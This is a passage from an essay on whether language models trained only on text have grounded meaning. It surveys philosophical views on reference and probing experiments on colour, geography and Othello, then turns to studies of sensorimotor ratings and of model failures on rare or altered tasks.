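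However, he calculated the mapping from known pairs of pictures and words, and the radio has a camera. Both examples suggest that a little contact with the world could greatly help a system trained on text. Without the camera, the radio's arrangement of words might still resemble the arrangement of colours, but the resemblance alone would not rule out Putnam's other interpretations.

### Borrowed reference

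Many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" cannot tell the trees apart. Putnam argued in 1975 that their words still refer to different trees, partly because they defer to experts who can. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already exclude elms. Externalism is the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as what the experts mean or where a word came from.

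Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Putnam concluded that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been using it for.

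Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which was in fact proved by Kurt Gödel. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand say nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence receives a string with the same history.

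This does not refute Bender and Koller's claim that no learner can recover the relation between words and things from form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they are asking a different question, which is whether a model's words refer to anything, even if the model has not learned what they refer to. Luke could not work out from the string who Peano was, but he does not need to know that for his use of the name to refer to Peano.

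On this view, a text's history can fix what its words refer to even when its patterns cannot. If engineers on Earth and Twin Earth trained identical models on identical text, the models would end up with the same parameters and give the same answers, but an externalist could say that "water" refers to H₂O in one and to XYZ in the other. Piantadosi and Hill may be right that examining a model's internal states shows which conceptual roles it has learned, but doing so could not reveal what its words refer to.

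Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that models belong to our linguistic community. They note, in favour of including models, that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at learning connections between words. A harder objection is that Luke may need to intend, at least implicitly, to use "Peano" as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and warn against holding models to a stricter standard than children. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think models are outside the community but their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

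Mandelkern and Linzen end with the hypothetical example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he somehow learns to converse, and one day writes about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he is referring to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world does not obviously prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we assume that he wants to get out. We may be willing to accept that he refers to things only because we make such assumptions, which are harder to make about a language model.

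Borrowed reference is also easy to have. A photocopy of Luke's message is about Peano too, though nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anyone. A language model does more, since it composes new sentences. Still, Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that its words may refer, not that the model itself refers to things by using them.

### States that training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière look at a model's internal states instead of its place in a community, and ask whether these states carry information about the world and were selected for carrying it. They argue that text-only training can supply the information, because people who perceive the world and act in it wrote the text. The causal chain from the world to the model is long, but so is the chain from quarks to a reader of a physics book. They acknowledge that models differ substantially from people and animals in depending completely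 on such chains.

For selection, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on what the world is like. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough, especially in narrow domains such as board games. They also accept that a model's states might represent features of the world that match no human concept.

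Fine-tuning for accuracy usually relies on people to judge what is accurate, which makes it hard to say what the model's internal states represent. Suppose the raters believe the myth that sucking out the venom helps a snakebite victim. Training would reward the model for agreeing, and so preserve a state that tracks the raters' opinion instead of the facts about snakebite. When the raters are right, the same answers match both their opinion and the facts, so the history of selection leaves it unclear which of the two the state represents.

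### Circumvention or cheating

Floridi and colleagues hold that a language model circumvents the grounding problem rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. On their account, a person answering a question can experience the world directly and can also read what others have written and interpret it as claims about the world. A model has no direct experience. It turns written content into tokens, trains on them and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets. In their view, the model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

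They express success on the model's route with set inclusion:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is a person's situation, including what they want to know. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the person can read in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable content. A model hallucinates if its answer includes anything outside the second set. Air Canada's chatbot did this when it told a customer about a refund policy that the airline did not have. The answer would still have been a hallucination if it had also stated the real policy, because one claim outside the second set is enough.

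This definition sometimes counts true answers as failures. Floridi and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna that correctly answers a question about programming. They class the answer as a failure because the chatbot's assigned content doesn't cover programming. By the same standard, a model would be hallucinating if it stated a new truth that nobody could have drawn from existing content. Their claim that hallucination is intrinsic to language models therefore depends partly on a definition that treats any answer beyond human content as a failure.

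Floridi and colleagues argue, against Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a model's states can track the world only by relying on the grounding that people did. But Luke's reference to Peano is equally second-hand, and Floridi and colleagues count reliable testimony among the ways people are connected to Paris. They need to explain why testimony can secure reference for Luke but not for a model. The natural explanation is that Luke has direct experience of many other things.

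They do not think cameras or robot bodies have closed this gap, because such systems process representations instead of having experiences. This claim is hard to assess without an account of experience, since the nurse's brain also receives only signals from her eyes and hands. They say it remains contentious whether much richer contact with the world could provide grounding in future.

Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, also holds that language models have no grounding, but he describes what they do as "cheating". Turing did not discuss a machine that could search nearly everything people have written, and Harnad thinks Turing would have dismissed it as a candidate with a superhuman set of crib notes. An exam doesn't show what a student knows if the student has crib notes, and in the same way, good conversation would be little evidence of whether a model's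 words are grounded.

Harnad also disagrees with Floridi and colleagues about what is missing. He calls the direct experience in their account a "pale abstraction" of grounding, which requires the ability to act on things and learn from the results. A robot that passed T3 would have that ability, so Harnad has a clear answer to the question that Floridi and colleagues treat as contentious.

### The difference claim

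These positions disagree about whether a text-only model differs in kind from a person with grounded words:

| Position | Does the model differ in kind? |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Yes, until it receives data that connect language to something else |
| Piantadosi and Hill | No, its concepts are less complete |
| Gubelmann | No, if feedback has taught it the norms of use |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Not in whether its words refer, if it belongs to our linguistic community |
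| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Not in whether its states can refer, though it depends entirely on people |
| Floridi and colleagues | Yes, and present cameras and robot bodies do not remove the difference |
| Harnad | Yes, but a robot with human abilities would not |

The claim that language models differ from people is weakest when it is about reference. If a model's words cannot refer because the model has never encountered the things they are about, then Luke's "Peano" and most people's "beech" cannot refer either. The other grounds for the claim, such as that models do not intend to use words as others do, are much harder to check.

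The claim is stronger when it is about recognition. The nurse can tell an adder from a grass snake, and a text-only model cannot, because it has no way of seeing them. Luke could not have picked Peano out of a crowd either. But unlike a text-only model, which has borrowed every word it uses, Luke has borrowed only some of his words and can recognise many of the other things he talks about.

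## What models trained only on text recover about the world

A text-only model can't recognise an adder, but its internal states may still be arranged much as things are arranged in the world. Writing about cities, for example, contains many hints about which cities are near each other, and a model that predicts the writing well may have combined those hints. Researchers have looked for such structure inside models, and have also compared models' answers about words with people's.

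### Probes and similarity tables

For every token in a passage, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a fact off those numbers. To find out whether the activations contain information about latitude, a researcher would:

1. run thousands of place names through the model and save the activations;
2. use the true latitudes of most of the places to fit a formula that predicts latitude from activations;
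3. check the formula's predictions for the remaining places.

A probe's accurate predictions show that the information is in the model, but the model may never use it, and the probe may have computed much of the answer itself. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether each tile of a game board was empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time, while probes that read an untrained network with random parameters were wrong only about 26% of the time. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so a probe's score means little without a comparison like this one.

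Representational similarity analysis measures how similar a model's embeddings are for every pair of items, makes a second table of similarities from human judgements or physical measurements, and calculates how well the two tables correlate. Because it doesn't fit a formula, the method is less likely to create a match that isn't in the embeddings. However, a single score can't show which similarities produced the match. On a list of snakes and hammers, a model would score well just by separating the two groups, even if it arranged the snakes at random. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the structure.

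### Colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied both methods to colour words. They used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models that learn by filling in or checking single words. For each colour word, they wrote simple sentences about everyday objects, such as a red skirt, and averaged the embeddings.

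For the similarity analysis they took the 18 commonest colour words and converted the distance d between two colours into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

This gives a similarity of 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.08 at a distance of 50, so colours that are far apart count as simply different. BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space, which means the two would agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Most of the match came from broad groups, such as violet lying near purple, lavender and pink, and the order within the groups did not match well.

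The probes did better. Abdou and colleagues measured how much more of the variation in colour a probe could explain with the true colours than with shuffled ones. The difference was as high as 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, but it was already 0.70 to 0.72 for plain co-occurrence scores, the same quantity that appears in Levy and Goldberg's formula. Most of the colour structure these probes found is thus available from counting which words occur near each other.

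Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well than those used in more varied sentences. Sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" gave no detectable advantage, although they are the closest that ordinary text comes to the assertions Merrill and colleagues studied.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of text-only models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, along with smaller sets of American and New York places, historical figures, artworks and newspaper headlines. Their probe minimises:

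‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds the true latitude and longitude, or the date. W contains the numbers the probe learns, and λ sets the penalty for making them large. The R² column in the table below gives the share of variation in the true values that the probe predicted for new names, using the largest model. The other two columns come from a stricter test.

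| Names | R² | Error, similar names included | Error, whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The stricter test addresses Gurnee and Tegmark's own objection that the map could be in the probe and not in the model. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still predict latitude quite well by learning to output 46 degrees north for anything in France and 36 degrees north for anything in Japan. So they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then tested it on that country. The error for a place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than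 its own predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the error for its places more than doubled but stayed well below guessing. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that broader groupings, such as regions that cross borders, could produce the same result. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a whole century of historical figures made almost no difference.

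Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name barely changed the results, which suggests that the model computes location whenever it processes a name. They also found single neurons whose activity follows location or date, and they report simple interventions on these neurons as evidence that the model uses the information. These findings don't show how the model acquired the information. Some may come from descriptions of journeys and borders, and some from pages that list coordinates.

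These experiments used small or old models, and they show what such models could recover from text. Gurnee and Tegmark used the true coordinates of thousands of places to connect the arrangement to the Earth, so the experiments do not show that the arrangement is about the Earth.

### A board reconstructed from moves

Map probes cannot easily distinguish what a model works out from what it has read. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a world that no text described. They used the game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the whole line. Moves elsewhere on the board can change a disc's colour several times, so working out who holds a tile from the list of moves requires following the game.

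The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small model to predict the next move. Each move was an arbitrary token standing for a tile, and the model received no rules and no picture of a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot account for this. The researchers also trained a new model after removing all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

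A small neural network used as a probe could read the state of a tile from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the model was untrained. Linear probes did badly, with errors above 20%, because they looked for black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe works well when it looks for this. Storing the board this way is also more convenient, because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

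To find out whether the model uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed it in the middle of a game:

1. They used the probe to read the current board from the activations.
2. They chose one tile, for example E6, and changed its colour on paper from white to black.
3. They adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe read the changed board.
4. They let the model finish its calculation and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the changed board.

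Each adjustment follows the formula:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the changed board, and α sets the size of the step. Adjusting one layer was not enough, because later layers draw on the earlier moves and partly restore the old board, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The predicted moves shifted to fit the changed board. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on its record of the board, which a probe alone could not have shown.

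*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models of different designs. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

The Othello model comes close to meeting Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referential grounding, information and selection. But the moves would fit a board flipped along its diagonal equally well, as the mouse and the frog were interchangeable in the first food web. Only the labelled boards used to train the probe determine which tile is which.

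An Othello board is also much easier to recover from a list of moves than the world is from text. The moves determine the position completely and contain no mistakes, while text omits most facts about the world and contains errors. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee an accurate map, since the taxi model predicted well even though its map included impossible streets.

### Ratings of sensory and motor features

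Later studies ask models about thousands of ordinary words and compare the answers with people's. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two large collections in which people had rated words on seven general features, such as how pleasant or concrete they are, on six senses, and on five parts of the body used in actions. The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters for about 4,400 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

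Individuals disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

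They also treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers and applied representational similarity analysis. For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only slightly lower on the senses than on general features, and dropped mainly on movement. Agreement for the two Google models dropped sharply on both the senses and movement.

The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports correlations between model and human ratings of words on individual features. For how strongly people experience a thing by seeing it, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For how easy a word is to picture, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.91. GPT-4's gains were largest on features associated with sight, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to its training on images.

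The evidence for that explanation is thin. OpenAI has not said how else the two models differ, and the same pattern was much weaker between PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that at least some of what GPT-3.5 lacked can come from text.

Models trained only on text may get poor results on movement because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Few writers mention that picking up a cup involves the hand, so text could be a poor source of knowledge about movement even for a perfect learner.

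### Training on people's ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words, again using similarity analysis:

| Fine-tuned on | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
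| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The gain transferred well between languages and, less strongly, from the senses to movement. Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised the score for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

The benefit of training hardly transferred between tasks. When the researchers trained another copy of the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, its ratings were no better than the original model's on five of the 11 features. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.53, whereas training on English ratings raised it to 0.83.

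Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings reorganised the model's representations, because the trained model did best on different words than the original model did. But they compared only the models' ratings, not their activations, so the training may have mostly changed how the model converts its existing representations into a number from 0 to 5. The poor transfer from questions to ratings fits this explanation. The training gave the model more human-made structure but no contact with the things it was rating.

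The original model, GPT-4o-mini, scored −0.08 for sight, slightly worse than random numbers would. It accepts images and can describe a photograph of an apple, so training only on text cannot have caused the low score.

### The properties people list

Rating tasks name the feature to be rated. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also tested what models produce without that hint. Following an earlier study of people, the researchers asked 21 models for the first four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: perception and action, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word associations. The researchers could then compare each model's mix of answers with people's for every noun.

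The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30. They gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

Translation does not explain the gap, although the people in that study answered in German and the models in English. In a second experiment, which used 236 abstract English words, the best score was 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91.

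Those ceilings make the gap look larger than it is, because they compare groups, and groups agree much better than individuals. If r₁ is the correlation between two single people, the correlation between two groups of N people is:

r_N = N r₁ / (1 + (N − 1) r₁)

The second experiment had about 30 people per word, so a ceiling of 0.91 implies that r₁, the correlation between two individuals' answers, is only about 0.25. One person's answers would then correlate with the average of a group at √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. Chlapanis and colleagues ran each model ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times than asking 30 people once. Every model still falls short of 0.48, but the best of them by much less than the published comparison suggests. The models' answers differ from people's in a stable way, so more runs would not help much. Running one model 100 times instead of ten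 on the German study's words raised its score only from 0.31 to 0.32.

Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words. That seems too strong, because the best score for concrete words was 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92.

The gap between models and people nearly closed when the researchers asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76. The human ceiling is about 0.89 in the paper's main text but 0.78 in an appendix, and by the second figure the best model is practically level with people.

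Lack of images does not explain the poor results on listing. Fifteen of the 21 models accept images, yet the two with the highest scores in the first experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, are text models. Qwen3 8B also did better than Qwen3-VL 8B, a relative that accepts images, with 0.37 against 0.27. On ratings of sensory features, the text model led by 0.81 to 0.30. The two models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that images do harm. (Whether images make a model more robust is a separate question.)

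### People born blind

People born blind offer a human comparison with text-only models. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny reported on what blind people know about the appearance of animals. Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise the evidence in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, writing that blind and sighted people agree on most aspects of appearance but diverge on colour. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people often infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, instead of remembering descriptions.

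The divergence concerns which animals have which colours. Abdou and colleagues cite other studies in which people born blind knew strikingly well which colours are similar and what colours objects have. Someone can evidently learn from language that orange is closer to red than to blue and still not know the colour of a particular animal.

Blind people can touch a dog, hear it and walk it, so they are not text-only learners. They can learn a great deal about appearance without sight, but this does not settle whether anyone could do so with no senses at all. Unusual answers about one sense are also a poor reason to deny that somebody understands a word, since a blind person who says she experiences snow by touch and not by sight still means snow by "snow".

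### Missing meaning or different habits

A model's unusual profile could come from missing knowledge or from how it answers questions. The instructions make some difference. When Xu and colleagues used the original question, which asked how strongly "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then changed "you" to "human beings", so the ratings are estimates of human experience. A person asked to list what comes to mind for "justice" may remember being treated unfairly. A model has no such memory to report, but it may still give the word a high emotion rating when asked directly.

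The movement scores in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues may also reflect habits of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, scored 0.12 on the feature for one's own movement, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, scored 0.69. The two models probably interpret the question or use the scale differently, since the smaller one is unlikely to have learned so much more about walking and lifting.

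Inside two of the Gemma models, the researchers found features that correlated with most of the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of the matching kind. So the information is present and can affect the answers, although it affects ordinary listing less than it would in people. The researchers treat this only as a check on their method, since artificially strengthening a feature doesn't show how the model normally works.

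Habits probably do not explain everything. If text contains little about how bodies move, models trained only on text may really lack some of that knowledge. A rating task cannot settle whether they do, because a person with normal hands might also give unusual ratings. Better evidence would be a practical mistake that persists however the question is worded, such as advice to carry a full bowl of soup while climbing a ladder that needs both hands.

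## What a lack of grounding should predict

If a model recommends carrying soup up a ladder, we can't tell from the mistake alone what caused it. The model may have been able to learn about ladders only from writing, and the writers may have left out something that everyone who has climbed one knows. Or its training text may have mentioned soup and ladders together too rarely. To test the prediction claim, we need to separate mistakes caused by dependence on human-made structure from those that would happen anyway.

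### Three ways for records to fail

Doctors, patients and zoologists observe snakebites and leave records such as hospital notes, textbooks and news stories. The records depend on the bites, but also on people's practices: what they look for, what they call it and what they bother to write down. A system trained only on the records learns about snakebites through this chain:

snakebites → practices → records → system

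A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what the system can learn:

I(world; system) ≤ I(world; records)

I(x; y) measures how much knowing y reduces uncertainty about x. The system cannot end up with more information about the world than the records contain, however it processes them. A better model can get closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires a new source of evidence.

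The limit does little harm while the records are complete and current. It should cause failures in three cases.

In the first case, no records exist. If an unknown viper turns up on an island, a system can reason from what people have written about other vipers, and its prediction may be right. But if the system predicts damage to the blood and the venom actually attacks the nerves, nothing in its records can correct the error. A nurse on the island would see her patients' eyelids droop, which is a sign of nerve damage. A programming language that nobody has written about poses the same problem, except that the missing feedback would come from running programs.

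In the second case, people's practices change while the world stays the same. Suppose a hospital records 40 snakebites one year and 60 the next:

recorded bites = actual bites × share recorded

If 40% of bites were recorded in both years, the number of bites rose from 100 to 150. But there may have been 100 bites in both years, and the share recorded rose to 60% because a new form also asks about dry bites, in which the snake injects no venom. Both explanations fit the recorded totals of 40 and 60. An automatic blood test for venom would distinguish them, because positive results would rise by half under the first and stay level under the second. A system with only the records could still get this right if somebody had written about the new form, so the danger is undocumented changes. A search engine has a similar problem when a page gains links because its owner bought them.

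In the third case, the world changes before the records do. Suppose a different viper spreads into the area and the usual antivenom doesn't work against its venom. Hundreds of pages still recommend the old treatment, so the system does too. The nurse may not know what has changed, but she can see that her patients have stopped recovering. The system's mistake lasts until people write about the new snake and the system receives what they wrote.

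In all three cases, a little evidence from an independent channel would help, but more records of the same kind would not. The channel has to concern the relevant subject. Years of treating snakebites would not alert the nurse to a change in tax law, however well grounded her words are. The prediction is therefore about a system's connection to a particular subject, which the system can lack whether or not its words have meaning.

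### The rarity explanation

The main rival explanation is that models fail on whatever was rare in their training data, regardless of how the data reached them. The island viper fits both explanations, because a snake with no records is also as rare in the training data as anything can be. Other situations separate them better:

| Situation | Does dependence on records predict failure? | Does rarity of the topic or task predict it? |
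|---|---|---|
| Common topic, accurate records | No | No |
| Common topic, outdated records | Yes | No |
| Rare task, everything needed is in the question | No | Yes |
| Topic with no records | Yes | Yes |

Simple ciphers belong in the third row. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "snake" becomes "toblf". To decode a message, a reader needs only the message and the size of the shift, so images from a camera would not help.

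In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse at decoding a message when the decoded text was improbable, even though the decoding procedure is the same. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones, and shuffled the words to make sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an original sentence, but only 13% when it was a shuffled one.

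Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor would not matter. Suppose instead that a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, and it gives the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but fluent one a fit of 0.01. If the odd sentence has a probability of one in a trillion and the fluent one a probability of one in a billion, the fluent sentence scores about 11 times higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation.

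The size of the shift mattered too. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers and which is about 60 times more common on the internet than a shift of 2. When the researchers gave it a message with a shift of 12 that should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

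A second set of experiments changed the conventions of familiar tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, including arithmetic in unusual number bases, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitar chords on a retuned guitar. In base 10, for example, 57 + 26 is 83, but in base 9 it is 84, because a column carries at nine. The models did worse under the changed conventions on nearly every task, and on arithmetic they sometimes fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy.

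Changing the number base resembles the second case above, since people's notation changes while the numbers stay the same. But here the researchers told the models about the change and checked whether they understood it, for instance by asking which number comes next in the new base. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so ignorance of the new convention cannot explain most of its errors.

Rarity explains the detailed results well. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When the researchers changed the compass directions on a map, swapping north and south usually did the least harm, possibly because some graphics software measures distance downwards from the top.

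Some of the loss may instead come from the changed tasks being harder. Wu and colleagues tried to make the paired tasks equally hard, but concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that musicians often transpose a melody in two steps. People in a hurry would probably also do worse in base 9 than in base 10. The models also stayed above chance on most of the changed tasks, so they had learned more than a list of familiar answers.

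### Reasoning models on similar tests

These results describe models from 2023. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, do much better. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words far more reliably than from the second letters. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters.

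o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely text. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, the model sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even where its accuracy was equal on both versions of a task, it sometimes produced far more reasoning text for the rare one, which suggests that a difference in difficulty may not show up in accuracy on an easy test.

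Tests from 2025 and 2026 only partly address this question. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message with a shift of 3 but failed in all five attempts to encode one. The correct answer was "udnler coptzh", and one attempt ended in "copthz", with the last two letters swapped. The model could get the steps right and still miscopy the result. Unlikely text can cause this kind of error, but five attempts at one message are weak evidence. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), giving models a general strategy for the cipher helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, so better instructions can recover some of the accuracy lost on rare shifts.

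In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models arithmetic problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed to solve an average of 40% of problems in any of the 32 attempts. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the unfamiliar notation can't account for the whole difference. A single attempt would also have missed some of the models' abilities. The smallest model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once.

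Language models still struggle with altered puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) pairs school problems with versions that differ in one small but crucial condition, and reports that accuracy often fell by more than 60%. When the change made a problem unsolvable, many leading models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, detected this in fewer than one case in ten. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar pattern in eleven models, and prompts for structured thinking reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. On probability questions, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. People also get counterintuitive questions wrong, so this last gap is weaker evidence of a lack of grounding than the others.

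Reasoning does not always reduce models' bias toward plausible answers. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, some describing likely events and others unlikely ones. With reasoning turned on, Claude's accuracy on hard questions about one set of complex sentences rose from 18.0% to 58.8% for likely events and from 15.6% to 60.8% for unlikely ones, which eliminated the small advantage for likely events. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on likely events than on unlikely ones.

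An experiment in *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) comes closer to the case of outdated records. Wang and Liu changed familiar facts in tables about football, such as the capitals of countries and the stadiums of clubs, and models had to answer from the changed tables. GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate on these as on the true tables when it had to read a single cell, but its accuracy was 10 points lower when it had to combine tables and 19 points lower when it also had to compare entries or put events in order. In many of the wrong answers Wang and Liu inspected, the models appealed to real-world facts that contradicted the table.

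The models did badly here even though they were given the correct information. A system with fresh sensor readings could therefore still repeat claims from its training text. But the researchers did not ask the models to reason step by step, and GPT-5.4-Mini is a small model. Most of the tests above used small or older models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Classifiers that receive pixels

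Image classifiers seem to have the grounding that text-only models lack, because a photograph of a cat records light from the cat itself rather than a description of it. But they can still learn to rely on the wrong features. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) recounts an experiment in which Robert Geirhos and his co-workers used pictures such as a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin. People usually called it a cat, while the networks tended to call it an elephant. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that could use only small patches of an image, and it still classified images accurately.

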